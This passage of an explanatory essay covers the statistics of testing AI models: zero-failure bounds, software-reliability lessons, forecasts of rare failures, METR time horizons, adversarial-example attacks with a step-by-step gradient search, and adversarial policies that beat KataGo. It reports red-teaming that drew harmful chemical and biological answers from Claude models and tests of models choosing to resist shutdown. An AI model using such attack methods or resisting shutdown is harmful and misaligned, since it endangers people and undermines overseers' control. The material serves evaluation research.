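Suppose the claim is that a model's failure rate is below e, and the model passes n independent random tests without a failure. Any failure would have been a less favourable result. If the true rate were exactly e, the model would pass one test with probability 1 − e and all n with probability (1 − e)^n. The severity of the claim is therefore

SEV(failure rate below e) = 1 − (1 − e)^n.

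As in the water plant example, the calculation at the boundary covers every other way the claim could be false. To reach a severity of 0.95, the tester needs (1 − e)^n to be at most 0.05. For a failure rate of 1%, this requires n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 passes.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean passes for severity 0.95 | Clean passes for severity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 90 |
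| Below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below one in a million | About 3.0 million | About 4.6 million |

For severity 0.95, n ≈ 3/e. Raising the severity from 0.95 to 0.99 takes only about 50% more tests, but cutting the claimed failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many.

The model that adds wrongly only when every column produces a carry fails on about one random pair in 400, so it would add 299 random pairs without an error nearly half the time. The tester would then correctly conclude that its failure rate is below 1%, but would not know how the model handles long carries.

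A tester can accept one failure if the plan allowed for it in advance. If the plan is to run 473 tests and accept at most one failure, the claim that the failure rate is below 1% still has a severity of 0.95. A tester who planned to stop at 299 tests, saw one failure and then continued to 473 has given the model two chances to pass. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass at one of the two stopping points 7.6% of the time, so the severity is only 0.92.

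The bound also covers only the failures the grader notices. If the grader misses half of the failures at random, a model that fails 1% of the time appears to fail 0.5% of the time, and the tester needs 598 clean passes instead of 299.

### Lessons from software reliability

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants worked through this arithmetic long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of only 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even a rate of 10^−9 failures an hour means about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

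A flight-control program may process ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so its failure rate per input would have to be below 2.8 × 10^−15. A program that just met the requirement would run for about 10^10 hours, more than a million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would cut the wait to 114 years.

Slower systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, testing for the same requirement takes 16 days. Language models are closer to this case than autopilots, because a developer can run many copies at once and compress months of use into a short test. However, someone has to decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes much longer than producing it. For a task like writing a legal summary, grading will probably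 limit how much testing is possible.

Engineers tried to reduce the testing needed by extrapolating from the fall in failure rates during debugging. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns even at modest levels of reliability. For one command-and-control system, testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. One reason is that testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years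 of running.

Another way was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in 10^12. But Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. A company also assumes independence if it multiplies a model's failure rate by the failure rate of the filter meant to catch its mistakes.

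Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a Bayesian should conclude from a perfect record. Let λ be the failure rate per hour, and suppose that the system has run for a time t without failing. A system with rate λ survives that long with probability e^(−λt), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. If every value of λ was equally credible beforehand, the belief after the test has density t·e^(−λt). The probability of surviving a further time s is the average of e^(−λs) over that belief:

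Pr(no failure for a further s) = ∫ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s),

with the integral running over all λ from zero upwards. When s equals t, the answer is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and an observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours has to watch for a billion hours first. The same holds for a count of prompts. With a flat prior on the failure rate, a model that has passed 299 random tests has a 99.7% chance of passing the next one but only about a 3% chance of passing the next 10,000.

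Replacing the flat prior with one proportional to 1/√λ, another common way to express ignorance, gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance of surviving another t from 50% to 71%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that how to represent ignorance is debatable, but no reasonable choice makes up a difference of several orders of magnitude. Someone who believes in a median life of a million hours after a test of 1,000 hours essentially has to have believed in it before the test. That belief would need its own evidence, and a developer's record of past successes supplies little. If a development method has produced nine good systems out of nine, an observer who started with a flat prior on its success rate should give the tenth a 10/11 chance of being good.

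Regulators can also avoid requiring reliability that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never let a safety case assume that software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 random tests without a failure, and separate safety mechanisms must provide any further reliability the system needs. In a later paper, *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop likewise accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, though in practice not at a level low enough for avionics.

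### Dependent questions

The bound assumes independent draws. Questions that share a passage of text or a template break this assumption less completely than five wordings of one question do, but they still tend to go wrong together. If the questions come in groups of m, and the correlation between two results in the same group is ρ, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent questions by a factor of

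1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 300 questions in 30 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 questions carry as much information about the average as roughly 55 independent ones (300/5.5). Putting 55 into the zero-failure formula instead of 300 raises the bound after a perfect score from 1% to 5.3%.

That last step is only a rule of thumb, because the chance of a clean run depends on how the failures cluster as well as on the correlation. If the model fails no questions in most groups and about half the questions in the others, the correlation is about 0.5 and the bound is about 5%. If half the groups each behave as a single question and the other half as ten independent ones, the correlation is the same but the bound is about 2%. A cautious evaluator would report the larger bound.

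The UK's AI Security Institute describes evaluation data as nested, with repeated runs inside questions, questions inside subdomains and subdomains inside domains. It warns that conventional analysis can over- or underestimate capabilities by ignoring these levels, and offers a Bayesian framework, HiBayES, that models them.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that a single score may estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions similar to those.

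Suppose a model gives the same answers every time to 100 independent questions and gets 90 right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%. Its generalized accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points, and running the same questions ten more times would not reduce that uncertainty. The textbook interval, which treats each question as a random draw, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

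Keller and colleagues compare simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, which other sciences have long used for grouped data. In its simplest form, such a model says that

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the question,

where p is the probability of a correct answer and the difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution. They tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. As NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the publication, explains, the method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. It also showed where scores came from. The models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the tables, they were more consistent when they met the same question again but differed more from one question to another.

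NIST recommends that evaluators define the accuracy they are estimating, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It calls mixed models "one promising approach" but does not prescribe them. The advice is sensible, but the narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and the bell-shaped curve is hardest to check in its tail, where a rare failure would be. Generalized accuracy also assumes that the questions resemble a random draw from some population. Benchmark writers usually collect questions they find interesting or hard, and no formula can identify the population those questions represent.

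### Forecasting failures rarer than the sample

A million clean passes can't rule out a failure that occurs once in ten million prompts, and widely used language models receive billions of prompts a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate rarer failures by getting more than a pass or a fail from each prompt. Because software picks tokens at random, a model that refuses a prompt once may still give a harmful answer on one try in 10,000. The paper calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Even when no prompt in a sample produces a failure, some have higher elicitation probabilities than others.

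The method extrapolates from how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The forecast is that someone will probably find a fairly dangerous prompt, although none of the 1,000 tested looked like one.

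More exactly, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assume that for high scores

log Pr(score above ψ) = aψ + b.

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line. Extreme-value theory gives some support to the straight line, because for many kinds of distribution, the distribution of the largest values drawn tends towards the Gumbel distribution, whose tail has this form. Other kinds lead to different limits, so the theory doesn't guarantee a straight line.

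In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, intended to draw out information about the substance. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, testing two Claude models before and after safety training. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or of a keyword in it.

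The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by an average of 2.4, a factor of about 250. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 100 on average. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

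Forecasts of how often prompts would exceed a set level of risk did better and were off by a factor of six or seven on average. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for useful content. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also tried 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, with multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown. When no system prompt in the sample had made the model choose the bad action, the forecast of the highest probability of that choice was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

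These results are useful because the zero-failure bound gives much less information. A thousand prompts without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which would allow about 270 failures in 90,000 prompts. The additional information depends on the straight line continuing beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most three orders of magnitude, and suggest that reaching billions of prompts would require "only slightly more extrapolation". Butler and Finelli were more skeptical of extrapolation in their own field. An experiment can show that a reliability model is wrong in the range that testers can reach, but the model's success there gives little reason to trust it far outside that range.

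Who is right probably depends on the cause of the failure. A refusal that weakens gradually as prompts become more persuasive should leave a trend in the sample, but a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase may leave none, because every prompt without the phrase can have an elicitation probability of practically zero. In that case, the ten highest scores give no evidence about how the model will respond to a prompt that contains the phrase.

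### Five long tasks

Thin sampling also affects claims about what models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's capability as a time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) has stressed that the horizon is not how long a model can work by itself, since models usually finish much faster than people. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

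In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Even if a model completed all five and they were a random sample of such tasks, the zero-failure bound would show only that its success rate on long tasks is above 55%. Running each of the five tasks eight times would give 40 results, but with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, they would be worth only about nine independent ones. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

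The estimate therefore depends heavily on shorter tasks and on the shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and found that difficulty for a model hardly changes between two and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere rises almost linearly with the logarithm of that time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

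The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculated that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate.

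Adding more long tasks would do the most to narrow the intervals. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the intervals for recent models became noticeably narrower. Before the change, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

METR published newer results in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. In one task, models designed new AI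 evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale, but open-ended ones need human judges, who are slow and may disagree, so large samples will be harder to get.

### Inputs that the sample does not represent

All these calculations concern the distribution that the tester sampled. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability varies greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Developers of language models can sample from past conversations or run a small trial with real users, but people put a more capable model to new uses. A model's success on public questions that it saw in training also may not carry over to new questions.

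In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that this kind of mismatch distorts METR's chart. He compares the chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier and the tasks that models can complete are much shorter. He attributes the mismatch to the need for tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems. If he is right, a larger sample of tidy tasks would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate for office work.

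A failure rate also gives every failure equal weight. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the example of a model that detects stop signs in photographs. In an ordinary test, a missed sign counts the same whether or not there is a pedestrian in the picture, although it matters more when there is one. An evaluator can sample pictures with pedestrians separately and calculate a bound for them, but only after thinking of pedestrians, so the evaluator still needs part of the list that random sampling was supposed to make unnecessary.

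A bound on the failure rate can still be useful after a modest shift in the distribution of inputs. If no input is more than k times as common in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. When k is 10, a bound of 1% becomes 10%. But an opponent who chooses the inputs can make k enormous. If a model fails on one in a million prompts from ordinary users, someone who finds a prompt that reliably breaks it can make it fail every time by sending that prompt repeatedly.

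## The adversarial view and the search for the worst case

The adversarial view asks how a model does on its worst input, which is the one an opponent would choose. Let f(x) be the probability that a model fails on input x, and P(x) the probability that x comes up in use. The sampling view estimates the average,

average failure rate = Σ P(x) × f(x),

while the adversarial view looks for

worst-case failure rate = the largest f(x) among all x in a stated class.

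If a model adds every pair of ten-digit numbers correctly except one, its average failure rate is about 10^−20 and its worst-case failure rate is 1.

The worst case also matters without an adversary, because the mix of roads can change. If f(x) is at most 1% on every road in the class, the failure rate will still be at most 1% next year, no matter how often each road comes up. A well-supported robustness claim would therefore hold through changes that make a rate claim unreliable.

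Since nobody can try every input, the adversarial view requires a strong search that finds no failures. The severity of such a test is the probability that the search would have found a failure if the class contained one. That probability depends on how good the search is, and research on image recognition shows that people easily overestimate this.

### How to search for a misread picture

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reproduces a famous example from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. A neural network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. When the researchers added a pattern too faint for people to notice, the network labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and the procedures that find them are called attacks.

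To the network, a picture is a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour at each point. For a picture with the correct label y, the loss L(x, y) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y, so the loss is high when the network gets the picture wrong. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters. An attack leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adding a small change δ to the picture:

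maximise L(x + δ, y), with no number in δ larger than ε in either direction.

The limit ε keeps the change so small that the right answer stays the same. Without it, the search could replace the panda with a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the right answer. A common form of the search goes as follows.

1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives, for each number in the picture, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. The method that calculates gradients during training can do this for all the numbers at once.
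3. Increase each number by a small step if its gradient is positive, and decrease it by the same step if its gradient is negative.
4. Cut any total change larger than ε back to ε, and keep every number between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label changes or the budget runs out, then try again from another random start.

A simplified case shows why this finds failures that random testing misses. Suppose the log-odds of panda against gibbon are a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour picture, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attack changes each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, always in the harmful direction. The log-odds fall by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9, which turns odds of 20 to 1 for panda into odds of 18 to 1 for gibbon. If the same small changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the log-odds typically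 shift by 0.015. That shift would have to be almost 200 times larger to change the label. Real networks are not linear, but Buckner says they are linear enough for small differences to build up through the layers.

Researchers usually report a network's robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that it still labels correctly after the attack. This figure is an upper limit on the network's worst-case accuracy for those pictures, because a better attack can only lower it.

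### How defences kept failing

Buckner recounts that simple early remedies, such as removing noise from a picture or rotating it, worked against some adversarial examples but not others, such as pictures with meaningless patches added. To researchers' surprise, many examples also fooled networks they were not made for, often into giving the same wrong label, even when the attacker had no access to those networks' parameters.

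More elaborate defences followed. Typically, one team would publish a defence and show that existing attacks failed against it, then another team would adapt an attack to it and bring the robust accuracy down. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and broke six completely and one partly. By 2020, researchers knew they should test their defences with adapted attacks, and many tried to. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen such defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

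Many of these defences had made failures harder to find without making them rarer. Suppose a defence rounds every number in a picture to one of a few levels before the network receives it. A tiny change to one number usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and step 3 has no direction to follow. The attack fails, although a change that pushes many numbers over a rounding threshold may still turn the panda into a gibbon. An adapted attack calculates the gradient as if the rounding were not there. The original attack would fail whether or not the network was vulnerable, so the test had almost no severity against the possibility that the defence merely hid the gradient.

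*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models attack defences of this kind, shows how much the verdict depends on the attacker. One defended classifier was 84.6% accurate before any attack. OpenAI's o1 reduced its accuracy only to 82.7%, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 83.8%. The older Sonnet 3.5 reduced it to 4.1%, or 0.7% when combined with OpenAI's o3. An evaluator who used only the first two attackers would have thought the defence excellent. Another classifier stayed at 78.2% against three attackers, which may mean that its defence is sound or that all three attackers were weak.

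This history led some researchers to replace the search with a proof (certified robustness), and others to check first that an attack can find a weakness they planted (the binarization test).

### Learning where to look

A camera is unlikely to produce a picture with an invisible pattern added. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead searched for failures only among situations that could come up in ordinary use. They tested two kinds of agent, which are programs that choose actions step by step. The first drove a simulated car around randomly generated racetracks and failed if it hit a wall. The second controlled a simulated human body with 21 movable joints. The body started in a random standing pose, and a fall counted as a failure.

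These agents were already quite reliable. After roughly 275,000 training runs, a typical humanoid agent fell in about one run in 110,000. If its developers had tested it on 300,000 random poses, more than it had met in training, they would have had about a 7% chance of seeing no falls.

The obvious improvement is to test the poses most likely to cause a fall, but this requires a way to identify them. A network could learn to do so from examples of falls, but the finished agent rarely falls. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the failure predictor, on records from earlier in training, when the agent fell much more often. It estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure, they drew 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new poses until the agent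 fell. For driving, they drew 1,000 tracks at a time.

The humanoid search needed a median of 33 runs to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The driving search took five runs instead of 1,000. Across five agents of each kind, the median reduction was 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for driving. The humanoid search took six minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing took 77 hours.

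Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the situations that had caused failures during training. This revealed no failures in one humanoid agent, because it had learned to handle those particular poses but still had its other weaknesses. On the driving task, none of the old tracks that could still come up in the test caused a crash. Developers who check each new version against a list of past failures risk missing other weaknesses in the same way.

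The predictor works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to how its weaker predecessors failed, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent developed a new kind of failure late in training, their search could easily miss it.

### A failure rate from a biased search

A search that concentrates on hard cases finds far more failures than ordinary use would produce, so the share of failures among its tests is no guide to the failure rate. Importance weighting corrects for this. The tester draws inputs from a distribution Q that favours hard cases, and counts each failure in proportion to how common the input is in use compared with the test:

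estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ P(x)/Q(x), with the sum running over the inputs on which the model failed.

The model that adds wrongly only when every column produces a carry fails on about one random pair in 400. A tester makes 200 sums and gives half of them a carry in every column. The model gets those 100 wrong and the others right. Sums of this kind make up 1/400 of ordinary use but 1/2 of the test, so the tester counts each failure as 1/200 to estimate the error rate in ordinary use. The total is 100 × 1/200 = 0.5, and dividing by 200 gives 0.0025, the true rate of one in 400. With 200 sums chosen at random, the tester would have seen no failures about 61% of the time.

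The estimate is right on average if every input on which the model can fail has some chance of being in the test. Its precision depends on Q. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x), so if one track is four times as likely as another to cause a crash, the test should raise its frequency by twice the factor. Because they do not know f, they use the predictor's estimate. With this method, 15,000 humanoid runs were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability, whereas random testing needed 510,000. For driving, the method needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000.

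These savings are 34-fold and 14-fold, far smaller than the savings in finding a single failure, because a rate estimate has to cover every weakness and a search can stop at the first. If the predictor wrongly treats some tracks as safe, those tracks will seldom come up in the test, and the estimate will usually be too low. When one of them does come up and the car crashes, the failure has a very large weight and the estimate jumps. Training the predictor on weaker agents gives some protection because it tends to make the predictor overestimate risk. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running ordinary random tests alongside and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures.

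Importance weighting also requires the tester to know P. Experimenters know P in a simulator because they wrote the program that generates the tracks, but P is uncertain on a real road.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go seems an unusually good setting for robustness. The legal moves are limited, the rules determine the winner, and the best programs train by playing against themselves, so a mistake that an opponent can easily exploit should lose them games and disappear in training. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, trains this way. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the most promising moves. Visits per move measure how much it searches. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

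Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

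The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues fixed this by forbidding such passes, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture.

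This second adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits. When Wang and colleagues let the unrepaired KataGo search ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, so it is not simply a better Go player.

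KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The new versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against these versions and tested two further defences (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The table gives the results that Wang, Tseng and their colleagues report.

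| KataGo version | New adversary's method | Adversary's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Ring | 97% | 4,096 |
| Practice on rings, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on rings, December 2023 | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on rings, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |
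| Nine rounds of training | Elongated ring | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 78% | 65,536 |

Every defence made attacks harder, and stopping one fixed adversary took little computing. But an adversary trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the nine-round version won 81% of its games against it. People find the various rings similar and about equally easy to defend against, so KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that reason as it does.

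### Which claim about KataGo failed

"KataGo is superhuman" can be a rate claim or a robustness claim. The rate claim is that KataGo beats strong players nearly every time when they play in the usual way. The adversary's wins do not count against this claim, because nobody plays like the adversary unless they are trying to exploit the weakness. Those wins do refute the robustness claim, which is that KataGo beats any opponent weaker than itself.

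The distinction matters more because people can exploit the weakness too. One member of Wang's team, an expert at Go, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Once players know the method, a failure rate based on older human games no longer applies to the opponents KataGo may face.

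Recent events fit both halves of this account. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. He began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Three games are little evidence about the handicap, since a program with a 75% chance of winning each game would lose at least two of them about 16% of the time, and Shin would not say that he could win consistently on those terms. In August, the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go, even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes his method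 as playing messy moves until the program collapses. This sounds like the weakness Wang and colleagues found, but a remark on a livestream is much weaker evidence than their game records, particularly about the newest versions.

### When a search finds nothing

The training runs against KataGo also show how misleading an unsuccessful search can be. During the nine rounds, some versions of KataGo seemed fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them won few games, but the last adversary beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training, and that the versions they faced were no more robust than the others.

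The choice of starting point mattered too. The adversary from the ninth round was already winning 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained against the same version from an early starting point, stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days and won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. An evaluator who had only the new adversary's result might have concluded that searching with 4,096 visits made KataGo safe.

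An evaluator who reports a failed search should therefore say what access the search had, what method it used and how much computing it took. Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness by the amount of computing needed to train a successful adversary. This definition replaces the claim that nobody can beat a program with the weaker claim that nobody can train an adversary to beat it using a stated amount of computing. A failed search supports even that claim only to the extent that the search was likely to succeed against a vulnerable program. The binomial distribution gives this probability for random tests, but no formula gives it for an adversarial search.

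A successful search, by contrast, proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before them. Years of ordinary games were consistent both with a very low failure rate and with a determined beginner being able to learn to beat the program. Someone choosing a practice partner can reasonably rely on those games, but someone betting money on KataGo against strangers can't.

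### Failures that people may be misjudging

All of this assumes that everyone can recognise a failure, which Buckner questions in the case of pictures. The usual explanation of adversarial examples was that networks had learned noise, accidental patterns in their training pictures that mean nothing elsewhere. Buckner draws on experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that count against this explanation. They made invisible changes to pictures so that a network would misclassify them, for instance labelling a dog as a "cat", and then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. The new network did well on unaltered pictures, so the invisible patterns must carry information about real cats. When Ilyas and colleagues removed such patterns from the training pictures, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate on natural pictures.

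Buckner thinks these patterns could be real features of the world that people don't perceive. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see markings on feathers that look plain to humans. He connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", and Goodman could find no better reason for preferring "green" than that people are used to it. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had given people a sense of similarity that works fairly well. Buckner suggests that a network may have a different sense of similarity that also works, perhaps better than the human one in fields such as protein folding.

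Buckner does not conclude that the network is right about the gibbon, because the patterns could also be artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph. Lens flare helps to predict where the light is, but it comes from the lens, not the scene. To tell whether a pattern is an artefact, he proposes tracing which design choices produce it, checking whether networks of different designs find it too, and testing whether changing it changes anything else in the world. The second check is weaker if the networks share a training method. KataGo's two types of network, for example, had the same blind spot for rings, which was a flaw in the networks rather than a fact about Go.

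Buckner's argument matters most for claims about how a network recognises things. A network that relies on patterns invisible to people doesn't see as they do, but it may still have learned something true about cats. The argument doesn't excuse a car that crashes or a Go program that loses, because hitting a wall or losing under the rules of Go is a failure whatever patterns the system used. The same is true of errors in many uses of image recognition. Buckner mentions stickers that made a network read a stop sign as a yield sign. People agreed on what stop signs mean, so the network was wrong even if the patterns it detected were really there.

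## The measurement view and what a score reflects

Everyone agrees what it means to read a stop sign correctly, but it is less clear what it means to reason. Suppose a model solves 950 of 1,000 arithmetic word problems drawn at random from a large collection. The claim that it would solve more than 90% of the whole collection has a severity above 0.999. But the model may only look for cue words, adding when it finds "altogether" and subtracting when it finds "left". If cue words give the right answer to 95% of the problems, a model that did this would have scored just as well. The claim that the model can reason about quantities therefore has almost no severity against that alternative.

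On the measurement view, a capability claim needs a theory connecting the score to the capability, and evidence for that theory. More problems from the same collection would not provide that evidence, just as more ordinary photographs could not show whether the networks Bowers and colleagues studied used relations or parts.

The view comes from psychology, where most quantities of interest, such as depression or mathematical ability, cannot be observed directly. Psychologists call such a quantity a construct. A measure has construct validity to the degree that it reflects the construct it is supposed to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) mentions an algorithm that St George's Medical School used to help choose its students. Its developers had trained it on past admissions decisions, and it learned to screen out women and racial minorities.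 Success at reproducing those decisions was no evidence that it could recognise people who would make good doctors.

Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that does better than most on one should do better than most on the other.

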